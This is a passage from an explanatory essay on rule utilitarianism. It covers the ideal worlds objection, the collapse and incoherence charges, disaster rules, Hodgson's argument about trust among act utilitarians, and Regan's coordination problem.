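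Rule utilitarians might say that intuitions about such peculiar machines deserve little trust. That reply is weaker here than when Smart and Hare used it, because the intuition is that one shouldn't cause a disaster for no benefit, which utilitarians especially should accept. Podgorski also points out that the machines only exaggerate effects that large groups really have. If everyone accepted pacifism, the benefits would be enormous, but a country that disarmed alone would get none of them.

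Even without a disaster, it can seem odd to count benefits that will never exist. Suppose people have always dumped rubbish in a lake and always will. If everyone stopped, the water would be clean, so the best code probably forbids dumping. Someone who pays to take her rubbish elsewhere obeys this code but makes no difference to the lake. Some people will admire her for doing her part, while others will doubt that clean water in an imaginary world gives her a reason to pay.

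Yoshimura also considers the objection that such theories treat identical acts differently. Suppose two worlds are alike except that one contains a machine that would reward everybody if they all did push-ups at noon, which they never do. A push-up has the same effects in both worlds, but some versions of rule utilitarianism make it a duty only in the world with the machine. A rule utilitarian can answer that the two push-ups do differ, because only one is required by the best code for its world. Insisting that this difference can't matter assumes that rule utilitarianism is false.

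Douglas Portmore raised a related problem in 2009 about people in a distant galaxy who can never affect us or be affected by us. If their well-being counts, the code that suits them may determine what is wrong on Earth. If it doesn't count, different groups will have different moralities, which Hooker wanted to avoid.

Rumbold (2024), in *The ideal worlds objection*, explains that the objection also applies to rival theories, including Kant's test of whether one could will one's principle to be a law of nature, and T. M. Scanlon's view that acts are wrong if they break principles nobody could reasonably reject. So the objection gives a rule utilitarian little reason to switch to either. Act utilitarians escape it because they compare only the results of a person's possible acts in the world as it is.

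### Replies that stay closer to the actual world

One way to avoid imaginary societies is to evaluate the rules that a society already has. R. B. Miller proposed in 2009 that an existing rule is binding if more good results from people accepting it than would result if they didn't. C. D. Johnson had earlier compared the existing rules with what would happen if people accepted act utilitarianism instead. Yoshimura observes that any particular comparison is hard to justify. A society that lacked one of its rules might have a better one, a worse one or none, and even a poor rule can seem good compared with having none.

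Perl (2021), in *Solving the ideal worlds problem*, makes a more radical change. Perl counts a good result in a rule's favour only if it actually occurs at some time in the world's history and comes from acts that the rule classifies as right. Bad results count against a rule in the same way. Results that many acts produce together also count, even if no single act makes a difference to them. Podgorski's first machine never runs, so it can't count in favour of jumping. If someone jumps and sets off the second machine, the harm counts against any rule that classifies the jump as right.

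Perl can still condemn McCloskey's sheriff. Suppose people in the sheriff's country trust the courts because of a long history of fair trials. On Perl's view, a rule that always requires fair trials gets credit for this trust. A rule that requires officials to frame innocent people when nobody will find out gets no credit for it, because that rule would have forbidden the fair trials that officials held in such circumstances. So framing the innocent man is wrong as long as the trust is worth more than the benefits of secret frame-ups. An act utilitarian can't say this, because one more secret frame-up would leave the trust intact.

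The verdict changes in a country where nobody has ever trusted the courts or ever will. The rule requiring fair trials can't be credited with producing trust there, so Perl's view will probably allow the sheriff to frame the man. Innocent people would then have the least moral protection where the courts are worst. A traditional rule utilitarian can condemn the frame-up in both countries, because she asks what the courts would be like if people accepted better rules. Perl avoids the problem of the machines by giving up that question, which was a large part of the theory's appeal.

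It is also unclear how Perl's view would forbid a disastrous act that nobody ever performs, since harm that never happens can't count against a rule. Perl leaves many details open, so there may be an answer. But according to Yoshimura, Rumbold argues in a separate paper that a more general form of the ideal world objection still applies to Perl's view.

*Act and rule consequentialism* responds to the objection by combining the two theories. Any such hybrid must specify how much weight an act's actual consequences have relative to the rules of the best code. If they have a lot, nobody has to jump at noon, but the surgeon may be permitted to kill her patient. If they have very little, killing the patient is forbidden, but a large enough reward from the first machine can still make jumping a duty.

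## Whether rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism or contradicts itself

Combining the two theories would be pointless if they always required the same acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers from the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s thought that rule utilitarianism faced a fatal dilemma. Either it collapses into act utilitarianism, requiring the same acts once fully worked out, or it avoids collapse only by contradicting itself.

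### How "do not steal" gains its exceptions

A hiker caught in a blizzard comes to a locked cabin. She could save her fingers from frostbite by breaking in and burning the owner's firewood. Suppose that if everyone in the region obeyed the rule "Do not steal", the result would be 1,000 units of well-being, and that this one theft would add 20. The argument for collapse then goes like this:

1. Rule utilitarians choose rules by how much good they do.
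2. If everyone obeyed "Do not steal, except to take fuel in a blizzard", the result would be 1,020 units.
3. The amended rule is therefore better than the original and should replace it.
4. The same is true of every other case in which stealing would do more good than not stealing, even if it would do only one unit more.
5. A rule with an exception for each of these cases permits stealing whenever stealing does more good.

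A code that required these thefts would have even better results than one that only permitted them, so rule utilitarians end up agreeing with act utilitarians about stealing. The same argument applies to lying, breaking promises and killing, so the rule against killing would have an exception for the surgeon too. Rule utilitarians would then reach exactly the same verdicts as act utilitarians, but with a more complicated theory.

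In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker describes a shorter argument for the same conclusion. If everyone perfectly obeyed the single rule "Maximize the good", they would apparently do as much good as possible, so the best code would need no other rule. Some philosophers dispute even this, but a more basic weakness of both this argument and the longer one is that they assume we should judge a rule by what would happen if everyone obeyed it perfectly.

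### Lyons on describing what a person does

The philosopher David Lyons gave the most careful argument of this kind in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). His main target was utilitarian generalization, the view that an act is right if everyone in the same situation doing it would have the best results.

Utilitarian generalization seems to disagree with act utilitarianism in some cases. Suppose a hundred people walk past a lawn each day, and each would gain 1 unit by cutting across it. The grass can survive 20 crossings a day, but any more will kill it, which would be a loss of 500 units. If all 100 people crossed, they would gain 100 units and lose 500, so utilitarian generalization seems to forbid crossing. But if only five people cross, a sixth would gain 1 unit and do no harm, so an act utilitarian thinks she should cross.

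Lyons argued that the disagreement comes from an incomplete description of what she does. "Crossing the lawn" leaves out that hardly anyone else is crossing, which affects the consequences. On a full description, she is crossing a lawn while too few others cross to damage it. People crossing in a crowd don't fit that description, because many others are crossing with them. However many acts do fit it, on this lawn or any other, none of them harms the grass, so utilitarian generalization also approves of her crossing.

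The point is a general one. If two acts are alike in every respect that affects their consequences, their consequences must be equally good. Suppose that *n* people do acts of the same kind, and that each act does *u* units more good than the alternative. Then:

Total gain = *n* × *u*

The total is positive exactly when *u* is positive. So it is good for everyone in a situation to do something if and only if it is good for one person in that situation to do it. Philosophers call two theories extensionally equivalent when their verdicts match in this way for every possible act, even if their reasons differ.

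Lyons's argument also applies to one kind of rule utilitarianism, which judges rules by the results of everyone's compliance and sets no limit on how detailed they can be. Such a theory allows the rule "Cross only when too few others are crossing to do damage", and it allows every exception to be written into "Do not steal". Harsanyi judged rules by compliance but denied that his theory was equivalent to act utilitarianism, because he thought people would expect different things of one another under the two theories. The argument doesn't apply to R. B. Miller's theory, which evaluates the rules a society already has, because no society has rules that cover every detail. It also doesn't apply to Brandt's or Hooker's theories, because they judge codes by what happens when people accept them.

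Even against utilitarian generalization, the argument works only if we treat other people's behaviour as fixed. Someone who asks "What if everyone did that?" usually wants us to imagine other people behaving differently, and we can't do that once the description of the act specifies that hardly anyone else is crossing. A defender of utilitarian generalization could therefore refuse to include other people's choices in the description. But she would have to explain why she leaves out these facts and not others that affect the consequences just as much.

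### Why a code that people have to learn has fewer exceptions

Suppose a town of 1,000 people is considering another exception to its rule against stealing, for things that the owner won't miss and the thief needs much more than the owner does. Each year there are 100 opportunities for such thefts that really would produce a net gain, of 2 units each. If everyone applied the exception perfectly, the town would gain 200 units a year.

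But people who accept the exception must judge for themselves when it applies, and someone who wants a bicycle can easily persuade himself that its owner will hardly notice. Hooker thinks there is strong evidence that people are bad at judging impartially, because most believe that the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. If the townspeople make 50 mistakes a year and each loses them 3 units, they lose 150 units. They also know that their neighbours accept the exception, and if each person loses 0.1 units by buying better locks and worrying about burglars, the town loses another 100. Overall, the exception leaves the town 50 units worse off, even without counting the effort of teaching it.

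The exception for blizzards would probably pass this test, because blizzards are rare, people are unlikely to think there is one when there isn't, and few cabin owners would worry about their firewood. So the best code is likely to contain some exceptions, but far fewer than the argument for collapse requires. The single rule "Maximize the good" does even worse, since people who accepted it would try to calculate the consequences of everything they did.

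This is a convincing reply for theories that judge codes by acceptance. An act utilitarian approves of each of the 100 beneficial thefts, provided it has no further bad effects, while a rule utilitarian condemns them all. But the reply depends on facts about people, and the theories might not differ if people were much better at following rules.

If everyone took the harmless pill that lets them learn any number of rules and never misapply them, the 50 mistaken thefts would not happen and teaching would be no burden. The exception would then gain 200 units and lose only the 100 that come from locks and worry, so it would belong in the best code. So would many other exceptions, and rule utilitarianism would come much closer to act utilitarianism.

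Even then, rule utilitarianism might not collapse completely into act utilitarianism. Suppose that people hate knowing that others are allowed to take their things, even for excellent reasons, and that this makes each of them worse off by 0.3 units rather than 0.1. The exception now does 300 units of harm and 200 of good, so the best code excludes it. The unease comes from everyone's knowledge of the rule, not from any single theft, so an act utilitarian considering one secret theft can ignore it, but a rule utilitarian choosing a code can't. The two theories are therefore not logically guaranteed to agree, even about people who never make mistakes. How much the theories disagree depends on human psychology, and given how people actually are, they disagree a good deal.

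Hooker protects his theory from the pill in another way, by leaving out of his calculation any generation that lives after a development makes complex or demanding codes much easier to learn. This prevents a future invention from changing what is wrong today, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong for people who had taken the pill.

### Obeying a rule when breaking it would do more good

Rule utilitarians who avoid collapse face the charge of incoherence. Their code forbids 100 thefts a year that they know would do more good than harm. Smart could not see why a rule utilitarian, who presumably cares about human happiness, should want people to obey a rule in such a case. Williams thought it "pure irrationality" to obey the rule after seeing that breaking it would be more useful. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, quotes both and observes that critics don't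 always mean the same thing by incoherence.

A person who chooses rules by their consequences and judges acts by those rules contradicts herself only if she also believes that people should always do whatever does the most good. Hooker replies that rule utilitarians don't have to believe this. Their theory consists of a claim about which rules are best and a claim that those rules determine which acts are wrong, and neither claim requires anyone to maximize anything.

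Hooker also describes a person, Sue, who could accept the theory without inner conflict. Her basic moral aim is to act in ways she can defend impartially. She believes that following impartially justified rules is defensible in this way, and that rule consequentialism best explains which rules those are. Suppose McCloskey's sheriff asks Sue to help him frame an innocent man, and the best code forbids it. She can admit that the frame-up would do more good and still refuse, because she does not aim to maximize the good.

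Woodard (2008) thinks Hooker has answered the dilemma decisively. Hooker has certainly shown that rule utilitarianism doesn't contradict itself. Smart could still ask whether Sue has her priorities right, since people will die in the riots while she acts defensibly. But that is an objection to her values, and an opponent of utilitarianism could face it too.

Hooker's reply is much less useful to someone who became a rule utilitarian because she wanted people to do as much good as possible. She has the aim that Sue lacks, and in the sheriff's case her theory requires her to act against it. Many rule utilitarians have answered that a society that accepted their theory would do better than one that accepted act utilitarianism, because people could rely on one another to keep promises and tell the truth. This gives her a good reason to spread the theory, but not to obey the rule when nobody will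 learn what she did and everyone's trust will survive. She is in much the same position as Hare's act utilitarian, who has a useful habit of refusing but knows that this refusal does harm.

Susan Wolf views morality as a social practice. On this view, someone can believe that the point of the practice is to bring about the greatest good without believing that this is the point of her own life. A football referee can believe that the point of the rules is to make the game enjoyable and still refuse to award a goal just to please the crowd. This removes the conflict in rule utilitarianism for anyone who thinks of morality as something like a shared institution. It doesn't help someone whose own strongest moral concern is how well people's lives go, and that concern attracts many people to utilitarianism.

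### Whether the theory still has a reason for obedience

Some critics accept that Hooker has removed the obvious contradiction but think a related problem remains. Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, argues that the theory is inconsistent if good consequences are the only thing with ultimate value. If something else has ultimate value, the theory may be consistent but is "desperately unmotivated as a form of consequentialism".

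Hooker argues for his theory by showing that it fits our moral convictions. He can say that these convictions are evidence for the theory and don't make any particular act more valuable, so the fit isn't the other value. Card anticipates this answer and thinks it only strengthens the objection, since it leaves nothing to set against the well-being lost by obeying the rules. The objection seems to assume that an act can be right only if its own value makes up for that loss. A rule utilitarian denies this and thinks an act can be right simply because the best code requires it. But she has to give up the idea that it is never wrong to make things go best, which was much of consequentialism's appeal.

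In *Sophisticated rule consequentialism*, Arneson (2005) raises one objection to Hooker's theory that it makes no sense to justify acts by appeal to the good and then sometimes forbid people to bring the good about. This objection counts mainly against rule utilitarians like Harsanyi, who start from utilitarian premises.

Rajczi's own version of the objection applies to Hooker too, because it concerns moral reasons rather than anyone's aims. Rule utilitarians rank codes by how much well-being they produce, so they seem to think that more well-being is always better. It is natural to think that we have moral reason to bring about what is good, and more reason to bring about more of it. The sheriff would then have most moral reason to frame the innocent man, although doing so is wrong under the theory. Hooker can't reply that this view of value belongs only to an argument he rejects, because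 ranking codes by the good they do is part of the theory itself.

A rule utilitarian could reply that well-being isn't the only source of moral reasons. Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, suggests that the best code also determines what reasons people have. If the code requires people to keep promises, everyone has a reason to keep a promise apart from the good that keeping it would do. This reason can outweigh the reason to do good, as it can in Ross's theory.

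Woodard admits that act utilitarians have a more attractive account of reasons in general, since they can say that every reason is a reason to make the world better. Under rule utilitarianism, it is harder to see why a fact about what would happen if nearly everyone accepted a code should give the sheriff a reason strong enough to outweigh hundreds of lives. Rajczi concludes that this problem is serious but not fatal, and that we should weigh it against the drawbacks of rival theories. That seems fair, especially since act utilitarians avoid the problem only by accepting the frame-up.

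### Rule worship and the duty to prevent disasters

Smart also used the term "rule worship" for obeying a useful rule when one knows that breaking it would prevent misery, because this treats the rule as a kind of idol. The charge is most damaging when obedience would be catastrophic. Hooker imagines that you can reach a nuclear power plant in time to prevent an accident only by taking his car without permission. A theory that forbade you to take the car would be absurd.

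Brandt and Hooker answer that the best code includes a rule requiring people to break other rules when necessary to prevent a disaster. A code with this rule would clearly do more good than one without it, so they have a reason to include it besides saving the theory from Smart's objection.

The new rule doesn't bring back the collapse into act utilitarianism, because it applies only when a great deal is at stake. In Ross's example, breaking a promise would do only one unit more good than keeping it. Hooker argues that when two outcomes differ so little, either both are disasters or neither is, so the promiser can't prevent a disaster by breaking her word. In his later work he allows that a slight difference can, in extremely rare cases, turn a bad outcome into a disaster, but these cases are too few to make the two theories equivalent.

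A duty to prevent disasters could also demand too much, since there is almost always another starving person to save. Hooker's limit on lifetime sacrifice prevents this, but the philosopher Robert Noggle objected in 2009 that it would allow someone who has reached the limit to walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond just to keep their own clothes clean. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, proposes that the code distinguish regular giving from emergencies in which a person is directly involved. Most people come across few drowning children, if any, so the code can include a strong duty to rescue them without requiring people to give away everything they own. This is a better solution than a single limit, although it makes the code harder to learn.

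The disaster rule answers only part of Smart's charge, because much avoidable misery falls short of disaster. Arneson asks why following the best code would be irrational and wrong when it leads to disaster but not when it leads to a near disaster. If a rule utilitarian makes an exception for near disasters too, Arneson can ask the same question about slightly smaller harms, and so on until any harm at all is enough to justify breaking a rule.

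Woodard's account of reasons helps explain why a rule might let you break a promise to prevent a disaster but not a near disaster. Suppose you have promised to celebrate a friend's birthday, and you can prevent some harm to other people only by breaking the promise. Whether the harm is tiny or enormous, you have a reason to prevent it and a reason to keep your promise. Woodard suggests that the disaster rule marks the point at which the ordinary reason to prevent harm becomes strong enough to override the promise. It would be strange if that reason vanished when the harm became a disaster and a different one took its place. On this view, a near disaster gives you almost as much reason to break your promise as a disaster does, but not quite enough. This isn't irrational, since any theory that lets one reason outweigh another will have cases that fall just short.

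### How bad a disaster has to be

How large a disaster must be to justify breaking a rule depends on the rule. Hooker thinks that preventing a fairly small disaster can justify breaking a minor promise, while stealing requires a larger one and seriously injuring an innocent person a much larger one. Woollard shows why a single standard would not work. If one death never counted as a disaster, nobody would be allowed to break a promise to save a life, but if it always did, a person would be allowed to cut off someone's legs to save somebody else.

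Leonard Kahn tested how precise these standards are in *Rule consequentialism and disasters* (2013). In his example, a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie. He should also lie if the number is 7,999,999, and Kahn keeps subtracting one person until the torture no longer counts as a disaster. Woollard replies that the subtraction never reaches that point, because saving even one person from a year of torture is worth a lie. But the puzzle returns if John has to cut off Harriet's finger instead of lying to her.

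Kahn believes there is an exact answer to what counts as a disaster. On his view, something is a disaster if allowing everyone to break the rule to prevent it would have better results than not allowing them to. If we could calculate both results, we could find the number of victims at which allowing it becomes better. He adds that every plausible moral theory needs something like a disaster rule, so even if "disaster" were vague, that would be no reason to prefer another theory.

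Woollard accepts the last point but thinks that Kahn's definition omits the difficulty of teaching the code. People would have to learn to see a huge moral difference between torturing, say, 412 people and torturing 413, but none between 411 and 412. Woollard compares this to learning that pain matters more on Tuesdays. Exact limits can be worth teaching when many people need a clear rule, as with a motorway speed limit of 70 miles an hour, but hardly anyone has to bargain with demons. The best code will therefore leave some cases unsettled, so that breaking the rule is neither definitely wrong nor definitely permissible. In such a case it might be inappropriate to blame John whatever he does, though he should still feel regret.

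Woollard's position is stronger, at least if we judge codes by the results of people's accepting them. The facts about learning that keep the best code from having endless exceptions also keep it from having exact thresholds. And most people would distrust a moral theory that gave an exact number of lives that would justify mutilating someone.

But this makes it harder for a rule utilitarian to condemn McCloskey's sheriff. Woollard defines a disaster, relative to a rule, as an outcome that the best code would permit people to break that rule to prevent. So the sheriff can't tell whether he may frame the innocent man just by asking whether the riots would be a disaster. He has to know how the best code weighs framing the man against preventing the riots, and if hundreds of deaths fall within its unsettled range, there may be no definite answer. That is still more plausible than the act utilitarian's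 view that, side effects aside, saving two lives would justify framing him. But many people turned to rule utilitarianism because they were sure that framing an innocent man was wrong, and in the original version of the case, the theory may not imply that it is.

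## Whether people could trust one another if all were act utilitarians

Rule utilitarians often say that people could rely on one another more if everyone accepted rule utilitarianism rather than act utilitarianism. D. H. Hodgson, an Australian judge, went much further in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). He argued that people who knew one another to be act utilitarians would have no reason to keep a promise or to believe what anyone told them, even if they never made a mistake in applying the theory.

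### Hodgson's regress

Suppose two friends have promised to meet at the tennis courts tomorrow. Both are rational act utilitarians, and each knows this about the other. An afternoon's tennis would be worth 10 units of well-being to them in total, and an afternoon with both at home would be worth 6. If one goes and the other doesn't, the total is only 2. If *p* is the probability that the second friend will go, the first compares:

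- Going: (*p* × 10) + ((1 − *p*) × 2)
- Staying at home: (*p* × 2) + ((1 − *p*) × 6)

Going is better if *p* is above one in three. Ordinary friends would put it far higher than that, because each thinks that promises are binding and knows that the other thinks so too. But act utilitarians don't think that a promise is binding in itself. It matters to them mainly because people expect its maker to keep it and have planned accordingly. Hodgson's argument then runs in a circle:

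1. The first friend has a reason to keep the promise only if the second expects her to.
2. The second has a reason to expect this only if the first has a reason to keep it.
3. So the first friend's reason depends on an expectation that itself depends on her having that reason.

However long the two think about it, neither can find a reason to go without assuming that the other will. Piper, in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, extends the argument to every act that gets part of its value from being expected. People will expect such an act only if it is best, and it is best only if they expect it. Sugden notes that Michael Bacharach later named Hodgson's kind of problem "Hi-Lo".

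Telling the truth raises a similar difficulty. Pruss (2022), in *Utilitarianism and communication*, imagines that Bob is walking to Megara and comes to a fork. Both paths lead there, but a man-eating lion is waiting on one of them, and Alice knows which. They are perfect utilitarians, and both know it. Alice can save Bob by telling the truth about where the lion is if he expects the truth, or by lying about it if he expects a lie. Both work equally well, so Bob can't work out whether she is lying just from knowing that they both want him to live.

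If Hodgson is right, promises in a society of flawless act utilitarians would not help anyone to plan, and statements would not convey information. Such a society would be much worse off than one whose members simply kept their word.

### Where the first expectation could come from

The American philosopher David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he thought that Hodgson had tacitly let his utilitarians reason only from the facts stated in the example. Real people know much more. If Bob knows that travellers at this fork have always received true answers, he can expect one from Alice. She then does best by giving it, so both can remain act utilitarians.

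In *Allan Gibbard*, an interview by Adler and Weymark (2021), Gibbard recalled asking, as a graduate student at Harvard, which agreements people would keep if they came to expect each other to keep them. An agreement between two friends to play tennis is one example. Once each thinks the other is more likely than not to turn up, going is the best thing for each to do, so expecting the agreement to be kept leads them to keep it.

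Peter Singer, in *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972), tried to show that act utilitarians would have some reason to tell the truth even without an established habit of doing so. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 15* (2009), he pointed out that a question usually has only one true answer but many false ones. Suppose a stranger asks when the last bus leaves, and there are ten possible times. If she is equally likely to believe or disbelieve the answer, a true answer gives her a one in two chance of catching the bus. A false one helps only if she disbelieves it and then picks the right time from the other nine, a chance of one in 18. Telling the truth is better as long as the chance that she will believe the answer is above one in ten.

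The handout objects that this doesn't work for questions with only two possible answers, such as whether there is a late train on Mondays. Pruss's fork is a case of this kind. But people who had learned to believe one another about bus times would have an obvious reason to expect the truth about lions too. Singer's argument may therefore only need to show how truthfulness could start with more open questions.

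Singer's account of promising is less convincing. He treats a promise as a true statement of what the speaker strongly expects to do, made in the knowledge that the listener will rely on it. The listener can count on the speaker to do it unless something else turns out to be better, even after counting the listener's disappointment. As the handout observes, this is closer to a forecast than to an ordinary promise, and people can't plan around it with the same confidence.

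Singer also argued that act utilitarians have a reason to keep promises because doing so supports a useful practice. Hodgson had anticipated this argument, and thought that people who formed a habit of keeping promises even when breaking them would do more good would have partly given up act utilitarianism. Act utilitarians such as Railton would deny that, since they think a good habit can produce some wrong acts. But they then have to admit that a promise is reliable because of the habit, not because of the agent's judgement of each case.

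Piper thinks that Lewis, Gibbard and Singer all beg the question. Saying that the friends will meet because people have kept such agreements before assumes that act utilitarians can keep agreements, which Hodgson denied. A proper answer would have to show that utilitarian reasoning alone could establish the practice of keeping agreements. Piper argues that the friends can't rely on habits left over from an earlier society either, because the people who formed those habits were not all act utilitarians. Once everyone has publicly adopted the theory, past behaviour is no longer a guide to what they will do.

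This objection shows that Lewis and Gibbard explain how trust lasts better than they explain how it begins. But it goes too far in requiring that trust grow from utilitarian reasoning alone. Hodgson said that trust would be impossible among act utilitarians, so describing a possible society of act utilitarians who trust one another is enough to answer him. Such people would have memories and a shared language. They could notice that keeping the tennis appointment is the familiar option without thinking that their grandparents were utilitarians, and each needs only a one in three chance that the other has noticed it too. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, likewise thinks that a social convention of promising lets act utilitarians escape the circle, and reports that critics have seriously weakened Hodgson's argument.

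Sidgwick expected truthfulness to be fairly safe among utilitarians. In a passage that Piper's *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation* (1978) quotes, he says that if we were all enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie while admitting that it would be harmful for others in the same position to tell it, because he would have no reason to think they would act differently from him. This still allows lies that every utilitarian in that position ought to tell, such as praising a friend's unflattering hat.

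Act utilitarians could trust one another about many things, though their theory doesn't guarantee that they would. If two friends each expected the other to stay at home, each would be right to stay home too.

### What people do because they expect others to keep promises

Even if Hodgson had been right, he would have shown only that act utilitarianism does harm when everyone accepts it. As Railton argued, that doesn't make it false. Fullhart argues more generally that a theory can defeat its own aims and still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. The effects of acceptance matter much more to someone who uses them to choose between the theories, as Harsanyi does in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) when he asks which version of utilitarianism would leave society better off.

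Harsanyi accepts that rule utilitarians are better at coordinating, for example when they vote, but he thinks their main advantage comes from two other effects. The *expectation effect* is that people can plan and feel secure about the future because they know others will keep their promises. The *incentive effect* is that people do useful work or invest because they can count on the reward. A family will plant an orchard if its right to the land is secure, but probably not if a neighbour may take the land whenever he could make slightly better use of it.

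Suppose a carpenter agrees to build a wheelchair ramp for a customer who promises to pay her when it is finished. The ramp is worth 100 units of well-being to the customer, and the work costs the carpenter 30. The fee would be worth 40 to the carpenter, but a charity could do 41 units of good with it. There are three possible results:

- The carpenter builds the ramp and the customer pays her: 100 − 30 + 40 = 110
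- The carpenter builds the ramp and the customer gives the fee to the charity: 100 − 30 + 41 = 111
- The carpenter doesn't build it, and the charity gets the money: 41

When the bill arrives, the carpenter has already built the ramp, and nothing the customer does can change that. Side effects aside, an act utilitarian therefore gives the money to the charity, for a total of 111, rather than paying the carpenter, for a total of 110. But a carpenter who knew that her customers reasoned like this would not have started work, and the total would have been 41.

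An act utilitarian can count only the effects that her own act causes, and she takes everyone else's behavior as given. If she breaks a promise to pay a carpenter, other carpenters may become a little more wary, but this usually does little damage to trust. A rule utilitarian asks instead what would happen if everyone knew that the moral code allowed customers to withhold payment whenever the money would do slightly more good elsewhere. Carpenters would know this before they took on any work, so the code would affect them even if no customer had yet broken a promise. Harsanyi calls this a "noncausal" implication of adopting the rule, because what the code permits determines what the carpenter can reasonably expect, even though the customer's decision doesn't cause that expectation.

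A rule utilitarian can use the same test to decide which exceptions to allow. The carpenter needs at least a 75 per cent chance of payment for her expected reward to cover her 30 units of work. If half her customers would keep the money because they had a slightly better use for it, her expected reward is only 20, and she turns the job down. But if the code excuses only customers who need the money for a medical emergency, and one customer in a hundred does, her expected reward is 39.6. She still builds the ramp, and the excused customer can use the money where it does far more good.

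Harsanyi assumes that everyone would know the best code because, in principle, anyone can work it out. This is hard to believe, given how much guesswork goes into comparing codes. His argument is better if people know the code because they have been taught it, as later rule utilitarians suppose.

A more serious difficulty is that the carpenter is not an act utilitarian. If she were, and always did what the theory required, she would build the ramp for nothing rather than leave it unbuilt, because a total of 111 is much better than 41, even with no fee for her. The incentive effect is therefore strongest among people who care about their own interests as well as everyone else's. Nearly all real people do, including those who believe in act utilitarianism, so Harsanyi's point matters in practice. But it supports a claim about the best morality for people like us, and does not show that perfect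 act utilitarians would go without all the work that ordinary people do for a reward.

### Reputation, contracts and courts

Act utilitarians can reply that people who break promises soon find that nobody will deal with them. Hume thought that fear of this allows two farmers to help each other with harvests that ripen in different weeks, since a man who took help one week and refused to return it the next would not be trusted again. Sidgwick thought that being able to rely on one another is so important that breaking a definite promise hardly ever does more good than harm.

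The figures for the carpenter support them. The customer gains one unit of good by giving the fee to the charity. If word of this made another carpenter refuse a similar job, 69 units would be lost. So by the act utilitarian's own standard, the customer ought to pay the carpenter if the chance of that is greater than one in 69. In a small town, where carpenters talk to one another, the chance is surely higher. The carpenter knows this, so the customer's concern for her own reputation gives the carpenter some of the assurance that Harsanyi thought only a moral code could provide.

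Liberman points out that a convention of promising doesn't remove the need to judge each case. The convention explains why a carpenter expects payment, but an act utilitarian customer still has to decide whether paying her would do the most good this time. If the customer instead resolves always to pay, as the two-level view recommends, he will sometimes act wrongly by act utilitarian standards.

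Where reputation is too weak, people can sign contracts and let courts enforce them. But in a society of act utilitarians, the judges would be act utilitarians too, and Hodgson argued that they could not credibly threaten to punish anyone. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, reconstructs the argument with a dictator called Rex, whom everyone knows to be an act utilitarian, and considers punishment only as a deterrent. If people will have exactly 20 opportunities to commit a crime, Rex won't punish a crime committed at the twentieth, because there are no later crimes to deter and punishment would cause suffering for no benefit. Everyone can foresee this, so punishing the nineteenth crime can't make anyone fear punishment for the twentieth. Rex therefore won't punish the nineteenth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier crime, back to the first.

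Regan replies that the argument assumes people's expectations stay the same whatever Rex does. If they did, punishment would achieve nothing, and act utilitarians would be right not to punish. But if punishing one criminal makes others expect punishment too, Rex may have a good act utilitarian reason to punish. He can announce this reason in advance without hiding his theory. In real life, criminals also don't know which crime will be the last, so they can't begin the backward reasoning.

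This is a good answer to Hodgson, but Regan claims only that act utilitarians *can* maintain a system of punishment. If Rex had hardly ever punished anyone, a single punishment might change people's expectations too little to justify the suffering it caused. He would then act rightly each time he let a criminal go, and the threat of punishment would remain empty. A customer in a town where nobody paid carpenters would be in the same position, because paying one bill would do little to create trust.

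Neither reputation nor the courts can protect a promise that nobody else knows about, like the one Smart imagined making to a dying friend. Páll Árdal suggested in 1976 that utilitarians have a reason to keep deathbed promises, because people die happier if they know that others generally keep them. But if Smart secretly gives the money to the hospital, nobody who dies later is less happy, so an act utilitarian can't count that comfort as a reason to keep this promise. A rule utilitarian can still count it, because the comfort comes from knowing that one's friends accept a rule of keeping such promises.

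## When each person acts rightly and the group still does badly

Two act utilitarians who each expect the other to miss their tennis game can both be right to stay at home, even though they would have had a better afternoon playing. Regan defended act utilitarians against Hodgson's argument about punishment, but he thought cases like this one show a real defect in their theory. On his view, utilitarians want each person to do the most good she can in her own circumstances, and they also want people who follow the theory to do the most good they can together. Act utilitarianism guarantees only the first of these.

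### Two people and two buttons

Regan imagines a world with only two people, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button and must decide whether to push it, and neither can influence the other's choice. The total well-being depends on what both of them do:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If both push, both satisfy act utilitarianism, because either of them would have reduced the total from 10 to 0 by not pushing. If neither pushes, the total is 6, and either of them would have reduced it to 0 by pushing alone. Each has therefore done the best act open to him, so both also satisfy act utilitarianism in this case, although together they could have produced four more units.

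Game theorists call an outcome an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. This case has two equilibria, one worth 10 and one worth 6, and both satisfy act utilitarianism.

However, act utilitarianism never rules out the best outcome. When a group does the most good it can, every member acts rightly by act utilitarian standards. Otherwise, some member could have done more good by acting differently while everyone else acted the same, which would mean the group could have done more good too. But every member can also act rightly when the group does less good than it could.

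Regan thinks that paying taxes and saving resources in a shortage often have the same structure. If a reservoir will run dry unless most households cut back, and hardly any do, a family that gives up baths suffers discomfort without saving anyone's water supply. Each household may therefore be right to carry on as usual, even though together they let the reservoir run dry.

### Whether they could reason their way to the better outcome

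Most people in Whiff's position would push without hesitation. J. L. Mackie, defending act utilitarians, thought they would push too, since each knows that the other is rational and well informed and has the same aim. Regan agrees that pushing is the obvious thing to do, but denies that act utilitarianism makes it obvious. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, then under the theory Whiff shouldn't push either.

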